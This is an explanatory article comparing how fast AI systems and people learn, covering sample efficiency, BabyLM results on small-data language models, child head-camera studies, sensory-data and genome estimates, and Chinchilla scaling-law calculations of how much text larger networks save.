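# Superhuman learning speed in AI: how fast current systems learn compared with people, and what learning many times faster would require

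## What learning speed means and how it is measured

Learning speed is the rate at which a learner turns experience into skill. In artificial intelligence (AI), the learners are mostly neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers example by example until the network performs well, and this has usually taken far more examples than a person needs. In the essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, trains on close to a million times as many words as a person meets while growing up. Yet a system of the same kind can also look quick. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than the median human player, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating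 Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). These findings are compatible because the first counts words used during training, while the second counts moves made in new games after training.

### Four measures of speed

A learner can be fast in at least four senses. It may be sample-efficient, meaning that it needs little experience, measured in words, games, actions or demonstrations. It may take little time, reaching the skill in a few hours or days however much experience it processes in that time. It may need little computing, measured in arithmetic operations or in the energy the machines use. Or it may cost little money.

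Suppose a person learns a new card game to a decent standard in 20 hands, over an hour. A program needs 20,000 hands to reach the same standard, but it plays them against a copy of itself and finishes in a minute. The program is 1,000 times less sample-efficient than the person but 60 times faster by the clock. If it had to play human opponents instead, at three minutes a hand, its 20,000 hands would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks without a break. It would then be 1,000 times slower than the person, although its learning method had not changed. If the opponents charged a dollar a hand, the person would pay $20 to learn the game, while training the program would cost $20,000.

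This problem arises in practice when people train robots in simulation. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared three standard reinforcement learning algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks. Such algorithms learn from rewards earned by trying actions. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed less experience than PPO, but PPO runs well on many simulators at once and often reached a competitive level in less time. Some of that reversal comes from the set-up, because Hamed and colleagues ran each algorithm in its customary form, and few researchers have yet run SAC or TD-MPC2 on massively parallel simulators. The time comparison also highlights each algorithm's best run out of six, while the experience comparison averages all six.

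The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) states within a single page that reinforcement learning needs a very large number of samples for each new task and that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught board-game program, learns much faster than human champions. Both claims are correct, because the first is about samples and the second about time.

Developers can often reduce the experience a system needs by using more computing, or the reverse. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) measures this tradeoff for one family of reinforcement learning methods. Updating the network more times per new piece of experience reduces the experience needed to reach a given performance but increases the computing required. Fischetti (2026), in *Minibatch persistency, eight years later*, tested a similar tradeoff in a small language model by taking four consecutive training steps on each batch of text instead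 of one. The study measured training steps, fresh text, time and energy. With large batches, the model reached the same prediction error on 22% of the fresh text but saved no time or energy, so it learned more than four times faster only if speed is measured by the amount of fresh text used. With small batches, it needed more fresh text than ordinary training did. The large-batch result is also somewhat uncertain, because a control run could not separate the effect of reusing text from that of the training schedule.

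One can infer little about time from price. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific coding tasks, Anthropic's Fable solved 67.1% of tasks at about $7.90 each, and OpenAI's Astra solved 63.1% at $3.56 each. After ten minutes, Astra had solved 49.6% and Fable 25.9%, and Fable took the lead only at around 31 minutes. These figures measure work done, not skills learned. Companies accept slow learners because they pay for training once and, as Patel points out, spread the cost over billions of sessions, so a method that would be impractical for educating a person can be very profitable for a machine.

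The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises reporting every budget that matters and warns that a method may look sample-efficient only because someone has simplified the simulator.

### The stages at which a machine learns

A language model learns in several stages, far faster in some than in others. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually detailed account of these stages in a family of open models. The largest has about 375 billion parameters.

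Most of the learning happens in pretraining. The model predicts the next token in a text, a unit of about three quarters of an English word, and training adjusts the weights to make the true next token more probable. Formally, training maximises the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over all the text, where xₜ is the token at position t. The K2 model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens this way, then on another 1.9 trillion tokens of longer and more carefully chosen material in a stage called mid-training.

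The team next used reinforcement learning to train five separate specialists, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Each acted in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a checking program scored the outcome, and training made the successful behaviour more likely. This took 4.7 days. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one model and spent 8.6 days on fine-tuning, which is further training on demonstrations of good work, using 330 billion tokens. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the opposite order, with fine-tuning first, as typical. In either order, the later stages use comparatively little text. Olmo 3, another open model, used 45 billion tokens for everything after mid-training, under 1% of the 5.93 trillion in pretraining, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment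 Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

Once training ends, the model can still learn a task from its current input, such as a page of instructions, two worked examples or the moves of a game so far. This in-context learning doesn't change the weights, so what the model learned is lost when the input is removed. The essay *35 thoughts about agi and 1 about gpt 5* reports the common view that language models need many examples of a concept in training but very few in context. It also suggests that sample efficiency may not be a single ability even in people, since learning to drive, learning a new job and spotting the trick in a hard mathematical problem may have little in common.

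Human learning also has layers. *More than MACs* (2025) lists short-term memory, which forms in seconds; sleep, which consolidates it over hours; lasting skill, which takes days to months; and evolution, which underlies them all. One can pair pretraining with evolution and childhood together, fine-tuning with a course or an apprenticeship, and in-context learning with the first half hour of a new game. These pairings are loose, but a ratio of machine to human learning speed that ignores them is close to meaningless.

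A public quarrel in November 2026 shows how loose comparisons of learning speed can be. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to talk of superintelligence by saying that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while machines with billions of hours of training data still cannot drive everywhere unaided. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) recounts one reader's reply that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training. A 17-year-old has been awake for roughly 100,000 hours, so counting from birth instead of from the first driving lesson changes the ratio of machine to human hours by a factor of about 5,000. This does not settle the quarrel, because billions of hours are still far more than 100,000. The puzzle-game result also omits prior learning, but on the machine's side. It counts Astra's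 moves in a new game and leaves out the text and practice that went into Astra beforehand.

Counting from birth for a person and from the start of training for a model gives yet another answer. *More than MACs* estimates that a human body running at about 100 watts for 25 years uses as much energy as training a 10-billion-parameter model. That is roughly 22 megawatt-hours, for a model far smaller than K2's largest.

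### Priors, and intelligence as efficiency

A learner's prior is what it already assumes or knows before it meets a task. The person at the card table knew what a suit was, that players take turns, that opponents want to win and that holding back a strong card can help. The program started with none of this knowledge and used many of its 20,000 hands to learn it.

The AI researcher François Chollet based a definition of intelligence on this point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In his account, people are born with a few assumptions: that objects persist and move as wholes, that some things are agents with goals, that small quantities can be compared and added, and that space has a geometry. Such assumptions make fast learning possible. The No Free Lunch theorem implies that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every conceivable problem, so a method that does well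 in our world must have assumptions that fit it.

People disagree about how much evolution contributes to human learning. Some treat it as the human version of pretraining, which would make the comparison with a blank network unfair. Patel replies that the genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the terabytes of weights in a leading model, and that evolution more plausibly found good settings and goals for learning than the knowledge itself. Chollet also thinks people inherit little prior knowledge. The genome's size limits how much people can inherit, but even a small amount of inherited information can save a great deal of experience if it rules out most of what a blank learner would have to try.

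For Chollet, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence because a developer can buy it, either by building in knowledge of the task or by piling on practice. A plain lookup table that copies the best response from the most similar past situation would master any video game, given unlimited recorded play. Intelligence lies instead in how efficiently a system acquires skill, relative to its priors, its experience and the novelty of what it then has to face. In outline, a system's score on a task is

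skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

averaged over a range of tasks and weighted by how much each one matters. The terms have exact definitions. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task well enough, H(S) its length in bits, and H(S | L) the number of bits needed to produce S with the learner's starting state L in hand. Priors are then (H(S) − H(S | L)) ÷ H(S), the share of the solution that the learner brings along. Experience is the useful information in each step of practice that the learner still lacked, summed over all steps and divided by H(S). Generalisation difficulty is the share of S that remains to be found even with both L and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in practice.

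As an invented example from the card game, suppose the shortest description of a good player is 1,000 bits long and the person's general knowledge supplies 900 of them, so priors are 0.9. Suppose also that each hand contains 5 bits of useful information the learner lacks. The person gets the other 100 bits from 20 hands, so experience is 0.1 and the denominator is 1. The program starts with priors of 0 and learns so little from each hand that the next still contains 5 bits it lacks. Its 20,000 hands therefore contribute 100,000 bits, so experience and the denominator are both 100. If skill and generalisation difficulty are equal, the person is 100 times as efficient. Comparing only the number of hands gives a ratio of 1,000, which is ten times larger because it ignores the person's prior knowledge.

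Nobody can do this calculation for a real person or a real network, and Chollet concedes that quantifying all of a system's prior knowledge is impractical. A simpler working rule is to choose tasks that both learners can master, set a skill level that both can reach, make sure they start with similar knowledge, and see which one reaches that level with less experience.

Gurevich, in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), doubts that this kind of efficiency is all people mean by intelligence, though he accepts it as one sign of intelligence. That disagreement is mostly about what the word means. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) raises a harder problem for the working rule, which is that a person with internet access may have, in effect, unlimited prior knowledge. "Similar knowledge" then has to cover what each learner can look up as well as what it remembers.

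### Speed of adaptation as the goal

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun (2026), go further than Chollet and make learning speed the aim of the whole field. They argue that the usual goal, "artificial general intelligence", rests on a mistake, because people are specialists who cannot perceive their own gaps. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is a great chess player by human standards but a poor one compared with an ordinary chess program. They propose aiming instead for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills, because testing every possible skill would never finish, but one can time how long a system takes to learn the next one.

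Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of any of these. Their reply seems right for learning speed, because people can't learn a skill that would take them ten thousand years.

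They describe their definition as closest to Chollet's, but reject his use of human performance as the yardstick. Their definition also differs from his in not specifying which resource counts, though they do not dwell on this. They refer to speed, adaptation time and, towards the end, efficiency "under realistic resource constraints". The card-playing program does sixty times better than the person when measured by adaptation time, but a hundred times worse by Chollet's measure. They also don't adjust for the head start that priors give a learner. A large head start is simply an advantage to someone who needs a working protein-folding system soon, but it distorts the comparison for someone asking how good a learning method is.

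The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, did choose a unit, the number of actions. Its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), on the benchmark of puzzle games that Astra played, lists data, time, computing and risk as resources, but the benchmark scores only actions. Internal reasoning doesn't count, so a system that computes for an hour between moves scores the same as one that moves at once. The score is a reasonable measure of experience, but it doesn't measure elapsed time.

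### What counts as superhuman

A machine learns at superhuman speed when it starts with the same information as a person and reaches the same skill with less experience or in less time. Sample efficiency refers to the amount of experience needed, and clock speed of learning refers to the calendar time. A system can be superhuman in one and far below human in the other, so anyone claiming superhuman speed has to say which they mean. The machine and the person nearly always start with different information, so the ratio of their learning speeds reflects that difference as well as how well each learns.

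The size of the claimed advantage matters as much as the unit used to measure it. Two people learning the same card game can easily differ in speed by a factor of two. A machine that practises 24 hours a day gets three times as much practice as a person who practises eight, even if its method of learning is no better. So a twofold advantage may only reflect longer hours or a comparison with an average person.

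Such explanations cannot account for a factor of a thousand, or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Measured in time, a thousandfold gain would cut the hour at the card table to 3.6 seconds, which is possible in a fast simulator but not against human opponents who take three minutes a hand. Measured in experience, it would cut 20 hands to a fiftieth of one hand. Nobody can learn a game from that, so a thousandfold gain in sample efficiency makes sense only for skills that take people thousands of tries. For example, a person might need 10,000 games to reach a certain standard of chess, and the machine 10. The machine would then have to learn as much from each game as a person learns from a thousand, unless it started with most of the necessary knowledge.

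## Learning language from a child's share of words

People seem to have their largest lead over machines in learning a first language. A child becomes fluent after hearing a tiny fraction of the number of words used to train a chatbot.

### Counting the words

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimated that the people around a child produce at most about a million words a month, and only about 100,000 where adults talk little. These rates give 60 million and 6 million words over five years, and roughly 200 million and 30 million by age 20. Steady reading can raise the higher figure at age 20 to 400 million. Other estimates fall inside this range. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on little text, uses a round figure of 100 million words by age 13. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes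 2,000 words an hour, heard or read, which comes to 200 million over the roughly 100,000 waking hours before adulthood.

A 2026 LessWrong essay, written partly against the views of the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, lists the amount of training text for several open models: about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. At three quarters of a word per token, 40 trillion tokens is 30 trillion words. How many times more words that is than a person takes in depends on the person.

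| Person | Words met so far | How many times more text the model had |
|---|---|---|
| Child of 5 in a quiet home | 6 million | 5,000,000 |
| Child of 5 in a talkative home | 60 million | 500,000 |
| Child of 13, BabyLM figure | 100 million | 300,000 |
| Adult, Patel's figure | 200 million | 150,000 |
| Well-read 20-year-old | 400 million | 75,000 |

Patel thinks leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which puts the ratio for an adult as high as about a million. The usual claim of a factor of 100,000 to a million is therefore reasonable for most choices of figures. In 2023 Frank put the gap at three to five orders of magnitude, because models at the time had trained on between half a trillion and 3.6 trillion tokens. The gap has grown since then only because developers have added more training text.

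These ratios compare totals, though, not the experience needed to reach a given skill. The 30 trillion words include many languages, program code, case law and medical papers, and nobody learns all of that from 100 million words. A better test is to train a network on as many words as a child encounters and measure what it can then do.

### What networks learn from 100 million words

BabyLM runs this test. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes its rules, which allow 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller one. The official main-track corpus contains about 28 million words of conversation with children, 26 million of children's stories, 22 million of film subtitles, 15 million of simplified Wikipedia and 8 million of adult conversation. Entrants may use other text instead. Since 2025, they may train the network on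 at most ten times its word allowance, counting repeats, because scores in 2024 had risen with the amount of computing used and no child hears everything hundreds of times.

The best-known test in the competition, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A network passes an item if it assigns the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing scores 50%, and individual people score a little under 90%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best small model, GPT-BERT, reached 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% on 100 million. According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), some entries that year scored about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion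 parameters. So a network, like a child, can learn everyday grammar from a small fraction of the text used to train large models.

The human score is a less reliable benchmark than it looks, because each person judged only 335 pairs, and a majority vote among them was right 96% of the time. GPT-BERT scores ten percentage points below that majority vote.

Rarer grammar is much harder for these networks. To turn "the dog that is barking can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can", which belongs to the main clause, and leaves the earlier "is" in place. Linguists have long argued over such cases because children learn the rule even though they rarely hear the examples that would settle it. Noam Chomsky's explanation is that children are born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Bazin and colleagues report that small networks did hardly better than chance at forming questions,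 and that training on 50 million words instead of 10 million made no difference. Networks trained only on transcripts of talk with children didn't reliably follow sentence structure either.

The organisers are more optimistic, and in a review of the first round, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) concluded that networks can learn robust linguistic generalisations from a human-scale corpus, though not yet in ways that resemble a child's. Bazin and colleagues answer that the results neither refute nor confirm Chomsky's argument. The two views are closer than they sound, because the optimists are right about common constructions, which any large sample of English contains many times, and the sceptics are right about the rare ones on which Chomsky's argument depends. By age five, after perhaps 50 million words, children handle both kinds about as well as adults do.

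The small models look even weaker outside grammar. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading entries on the public leaderboard for the 10-million-word track as of 8 September 2026. They scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, a grammar test, but between 36 and 41 on a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing would score 37.5. On tracking what is in a box after someone has moved things around, they scored between 17% and 29%. Guessing would score 20% if that test offered five possible answers, as its 2025 version did. These models had only 10 million words to learn from, though, which a child in a talkative home hears in ten months.

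The top entry on that leaderboard came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system at Zhejiang University that read the literature, devised the methods and ran the experiments itself. Its second model averaged 42.25 overall, against 42.02 for its first and 41.80 for the best outside entry, so automated research has so far raised the top score by less than half a point. Results in other languages are broadly similar to English results. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives the best grammar scores on the new multilingual track in May as about 81% for English, 82% for Dutch and 79% for Chinese.

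Two of the missing abilities matter especially for learning speed. One is sensitivity to the norms of conversation, such as giving a relevant answer. Charpentier and colleagues single out a study by Askari and others in which models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children on this ability. The other is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the input. The organisers wanted to replace some of their tests with simple prompts but gave up because models of this size could not do this reliably. They cite earlier work in which the internal circuits needed for in-context learning formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times the 100-million-word allowance. Frank points out that even a child who has heard very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

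The gap between the number of words models and children need varies widely by skill. It is small for common grammar. For learning a task from context, it is at least 20 to 40 times, since forming the circuits is only a first step. The factor of 100,000 or more applies to the whole corpus of a leading model, most of which covers things children never learn.

### What helped, and why curricula did little

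The methods that worked best in BabyLM changed either what the network had to predict or how its parts were connected. A masked model fills in blanks using the words on both sides, whereas a standard model predicts the next word. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, is trained to do both. Masking can hide different words on each pass over the text, so the same sentence can provide new exercises. AMLM, which had the best language scores in the 2025 small track, hides the words it finds hard to predict more often than the easy ones. The model with the best language scores in the larger track used diffusion, a related method.

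Bazin and colleagues list a masked model that scored 80% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words, and a next-word model, GPT-2, that scored 75% after 100 million. The models also differ in design, so the gap can't be attributed to the prediction task alone, but together the two differences more than made up for a tenfold difference in text.

Progress has slowed since. In 2025 the best competition entry in the larger track averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while one of the organisers' GPT-BERT baselines scored 63.0. In the smaller track AMLM beat the best baseline by one point. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, improved on standard networks at both data limits by running text through the same layers repeatedly.

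Entrants have worked mostly on curricula, which give the network easy text first and hard text later, an approach that appeals because adults simplify their speech to small children. Teams have ranked text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical depth, but none of these orderings has brought a consistent gain. Orderings that depend on the network's own state have done better, for example those that favour the text that currently has the most influence on its predictions. The most likely reason is that what a person finds simple is a poor guide to what a network can use at a given moment.

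Curricula may also not be the reason children learn quickly. According to the LessWrong essay answering Byrnes, they probably don't matter much, because children learn most of what they know without anything like a syllabus, and adults become fluent faster by immersion than in a classroom.

The evidence is mixed on whether the content of the text matters. Two copies of GPT-2, one trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children and the other on the same amount of Wikipedia, got the same BLiMP score. In another comparison, child-oriented text gave better results. Bazin and colleagues infer that children and networks learn by different computations, or that children respond to things a transcript leaves out, such as who is talking to them.

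Frank suggested that back-and-forth conversation might explain some of the gap. BabyLM tested this idea in 2025 with a track in which a larger model acted as teacher. In the winning entry, the small model wrote endings to stories, the teacher graded them for coherence, readability and creativity, and training reinforced the better ones. The entry scored 54.4 against a baseline of 54.1, and nothing in the track beat the best models that only read text. Grades from a language model are a poor substitute for conversation with a parent, so this result is stronger evidence against the method than against Frank's idea.

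### Learning from a camera on a child's head

Researchers can also train a network on some of what a child sees. For the SAYCam collection, three infants wore head cameras every week from about 6 to 32 months of age. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) puts the recording time at roughly two hours a week and reports 194 hours of video from one of the children. A newer collection, BabyView, has more than 800 hours from 31 children, according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026).

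The best-known result comes from CVCL, a model that Vong and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024. It learned from 61 hours of one child's recordings. One network turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the words an adult was saying at that moment. Training makes the two lists similar when the frame and words come from the same moment and dissimilar when they don't. If adults tend to say "ball" when a ball is in view, the word and the sight of the object end up with similar lists. CVCL learned what a number of words refer to and recognised new examples.

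A child is awake for about 8,000 hours over two years, so CVCL learned from less than 1% of the child's experience in that period. This is good evidence that a generic network can learn some word meanings from very little experience, with no inborn knowledge of language. But the skill is modest. The standard test images from this child's recordings cover 26 kinds of object, whereas a child usually combines words into sentences by 30 months.

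These models also learn under easier conditions than a child does. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) points out that CVCL and similar models were trained on shuffled data several times over, while a child gets it once and in order. The raw recordings are also hard to learn from, because adults often talk about things that are out of view. For *BabyVLM-V2* (2025), researchers kept 138 of SAYCam's 478 hours as usable pairs of video and speech, selecting them with a network already trained on other data to match video to text, a filter that infants don't have. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) instead built in a tendency to follow objects over time before attaching words to them, much as some psychologists think infants do. This raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over CVCL.

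### Whether the senses make up the difference

The head-camera work bears on the most common objection to the word count, that it leaves out nearly everything a child takes in. In 2024, Yann LeCun estimated how much visual data a child receives in the first four years of life. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and by 16,000 waking hours, and got 1.15 petabytes. A training corpus of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each is 20 terabytes. By this estimate, a four-year-old has received about 57 times as much data as the model, and a 12-year-old, at the same rate, about 170 times as much.

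The essay answering Byrnes revises this calculation:

- Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest about 10 bits per second for each fibre, where LeCun had assumed 80.
- The two eyes see much the same scene, so together they carry perhaps 1.2 times as much information as one eye. With a million fibres per eye, that makes 12 million bits a second.
- Over 200 million waking seconds up to age 12, the total is 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits.
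- A large text corpus now has 40 trillion tokens. At about one bit of real information per character and four characters per token, it holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits.

The child is still ahead, by about 15 to 1. The essay counts four times as many tokens as LeCun at a quarter of the bits each, so its text total in bits is the same as his. The drop in the ratio from 170 to 15 therefore comes entirely from the lower estimate for the eye.

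This estimate would erase the human advantage, since the person would have had more data than the machine, but it is generous. It counts 12 million bits a second even when a child is staring at the ceiling, and it makes no allowance for how repetitive the visual world is over longer periods, a limitation acknowledged in the essay. Patel allows only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for everything a person senses before adulthood. Compared with 40 trillion tokens, that leaves a gap of roughly a hundred to several thousand times. At 4 bits per token, the retina estimate would be 600 trillion tokens, over a thousand times Patel's figure, which covers a longer childhood. Nobody knows how much of what reaches the eye is worth learning from, and this uncertainty outweighs everything else in the calculation.

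Patel and Byrnes avoid this problem by pointing to people born blind, deaf, or both, who miss out on knowledge that depends directly on the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as anyone else. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision makes up more than 99% of the data reaching the brain. Applying that figure to the retina estimate would leave a blind 12-year-old with about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits, a seventh of what the text corpus holds. The child would no longer have an advantage in data, yet their abilities would be nearly the same as a sighted child's. Patel considers deaf people who rely on signing and reading even stronger evidence, because he estimates that they take in far fewer than 200 million words.

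This argument is strong against explaining human learning by the volume of sensation, but weaker against the idea that some sensation matters. A blind child still handles objects, moves through rooms, hears voices and finds out what happens when things fall, and might learn as much from a little of this experience as from a great deal of text. Patel and Byrnes also argue from common knowledge and cite no studies. Byrnes adds that a fair count would include the images that leading models train on.

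BabyLM offers a little evidence on whether pictures help networks learn language. In 2025 the better of two baselines trained on captioned images averaged 55.8 on language tasks, against 63.0 for the best text-only baseline, and no entrant in the image track beat the baselines. Half of the words in the image corpus were captions, so the networks had less ordinary language to learn from. One team also argued that the picture data supplied to entrants limited everyone's performance.

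Cutting the volume of experience a hundredfold does people little harm, so differences in volume leave most of the factor of 100,000 unexplained. Touch, movement and conversation could still account for part of it if the kind of experience matters, but no experiment has yet measured how much.

### What evolution could have supplied

Another objection is that people don't start from nothing, because evolution has already pretrained them. Patel replied that the genome is too small to hold a leading model's weights. He put its size at 3 gigabytes, but it is even smaller. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four letters and so worth 2 bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. Only 1–2% of it codes for proteins. A brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, and the genome has about one bit for every 17,000 of them, which is too little to store a copy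 of a trained network.

The genome is large, however, compared with the words a child hears. A hundred million words are about 133 million tokens, or some 530 million bits at 4 bits each, while the genome holds 6 billion bits. Even the part that codes for proteins would hold between a tenth and a quarter as much information as the words a child hears by the age of 13. The genome therefore has room for a good deal of general guidance, though it can't supply the vocabulary of English, which is far too recent and which a child born anywhere can learn.

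Such guidance might be wired in. The wiring could include assumptions about objects and agents, like those Chollet lists, or it could just make such ideas quick to learn, a more modest proposal that Frank cites. Chomsky's constraints on grammar would be another example of such wiring.

Evolution might also have found a better learning rule. Networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it, and the brain almost certainly does something else. The essay answering Byrnes argues that this is unlikely to explain much, because the biologically plausible rules that researchers have tried do no better than backpropagation on computers, and often do worse, though these results are evidence only against rules people have thought of.

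The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued for a third possibility, inborn goals, in a December 2025 interview with Patel. A language model has one loss function throughout pretraining, the error in its next-token predictions. Marblestone suggests that evolution produced many loss functions for different areas of the brain, and that they switch on at different stages of development. An infant might first get an inner reward for looking at faces, and later for working out what a person is pointing at. BabyLM's entrants have changed the order of the training text, but they haven't tried this kind of curriculum, in which the learner's goals would change as it develops. In the competition, new training objectives helped and new orderings mostly didn't, which is consistent with Marblestone's idea but doesn't test it.

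Hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for approval may similarly steer a child towards useful experiences. Such rewards could be compact enough to fit in a genome but still hard to rediscover, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years to tune them. Byrnes has written at length about reward functions, but he thinks they explain little of the gap. He attributes most of it to a way of learning that AI researchers haven't found yet, in which the brain builds a model of the world and uses it to plan.

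Lee and colleagues (2026) gave a network a small, wordless head start. Before training it on ordinary text, they trained it on about 160 million tokens of patterns from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple hidden rules. A short program can generate these patterns, so a genome could easily hold something equivalent. The network then learned from text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one without the head start, and the patterns helped more than extra web text did, even with ten times as many tokens of web text. A larger network would also need less data, though Patel estimates the reduction at no more than about tenfold.

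The genome is thus too small for evolution to have stored trained weights in it, but we can't infer from its size how much of the factor of 100,000 comes from better wiring, rules and goals. Patel also argues that evolution doesn't fully explain the gap, because even after pretraining, models need far more examples than an educated person to learn a new skill.

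## Training language models on little data with unlimited computing

By using an enormous amount of computing, the best experiments so far have matched ordinary training with about a quarter to a tenth of the text. This reduction is real, but small compared with the gap between people and leading models, which take in at least 100,000 times as much text as people do.

### What a larger network saves

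In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to several hundred training runs. It is known as the Chinchilla law, after a model they trained with its help, and it is the best-known scaling law, meaning a formula that predicts a network's performance from the resources spent on it. Here it predicts the loss, or average error in next-token prediction:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, each read once. E is the error that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the error from too small a network, and B/D^β is the error from too little text. The published exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

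The errors from size and data add together, so a bigger network can eliminate the size error without reducing the data error. Patel uses this to argue that size can't make up the difference between machines and people. We can calculate exactly how much data a bigger network would save.

Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a fixed computing budget fixes the product of N and D. A developer seeking the lowest loss for that budget will trade parameters against tokens until a 1% increase in either one would help equally. That happens when

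αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The size error is then β/α times the data error, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now suppose parameters become free and unlimited. The size error disappears, and a smaller amount of text, D′, gives the same loss as before if

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

Solving for the share of the text that the developer still needs gives

D′/D = (1 + β/α)^(−1/β).

With the published exponents, 1 + β/α is 1.82, so removing the size error lets the data error grow by 82% without raising the total loss. Loss depends so weakly on data that this increase allows training on 8.5 times less text. Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected the fit, and their exponents allow about 7 times less. Patel rounds the figure to 10.

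Training on 100,000 times less text would multiply the data error by 25, and unlimited parameters make room for a factor of 1.8.

This derivation starts from a model with the best balance of size and text, roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Many models are far from that balance. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers who want a model to be cheap to run may train a small network on 2,000 tokens per parameter. By the same formula, such a model needs about 20 times as much text as a balanced model with the same loss, and unlimited parameters would reduce the text it needs by a factor of more than 150. Part of the data gap for small models is therefore a commercial choice. The largest models have less to gain, since the biggest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 37 per parameter.

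### The brain as a very large network

Some people think this argument understates the importance of size, and that humans learn from little data because their brains are enormous. The human brain has an estimated 100 trillion to 150 trillion synapses, while Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 to 30 times as large as these models.

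Under the Chinchilla law, that difference has only a modest effect. Giving a balanced model 30 times as many parameters would cut the text it needs by a factor of about 5. But applying the law to the brain means extrapolating far beyond the conditions in which it was fitted. An adult who has encountered 200 million words has taken in about 270 million tokens. With 150 trillion synapses, the brain has more than 500,000 synapses per token, while a balanced model has one parameter for every 20 tokens. The brain's ratio is about ten million times higher.

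Somebody could in principle train a network with 150 trillion parameters on 270 million tokens. Reading them once would take about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. It would be harder to store the network, whose weights alone would fill 300 terabytes at two bytes each, and to find a training method that stops it from simply memorising its text.

The comparison also assumes that a synapse stores about as much useful information as a weight, although synapses are noisy and their strength can change from one moment to the next. It includes synapses that control breathing and balance, as if they were available for learning language. And it counts only words as data, although a child's synapses also adjust to everything the child sees and does. Researchers have measured how extra parameters help a network trained by backpropagation, but not what extra synapses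 do for a brain. I would not rely much on the synapse count either way, and we can't tell from the brain's size or the Chinchilla law what a very large artificial network could learn with a different training recipe.

### Getting more out of the same text

Kim and colleagues at Stanford tested different training recipes on 200 million tokens of web text, or about 150 million words, with no limit on computing. They were interested in a future shortage of text, because each year the computing used for pretraining grows about fourfold while the amount of text on the web grows by about 3%.

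The experiments began with what developers usually do when text runs short, which is to repeat it and enlarge the network. Both eventually caused overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Under the Chinchilla law, adding parameters never hurts. Because it did hurt here, a developer can't get the 8.5-fold saving just by buying a bigger computer.

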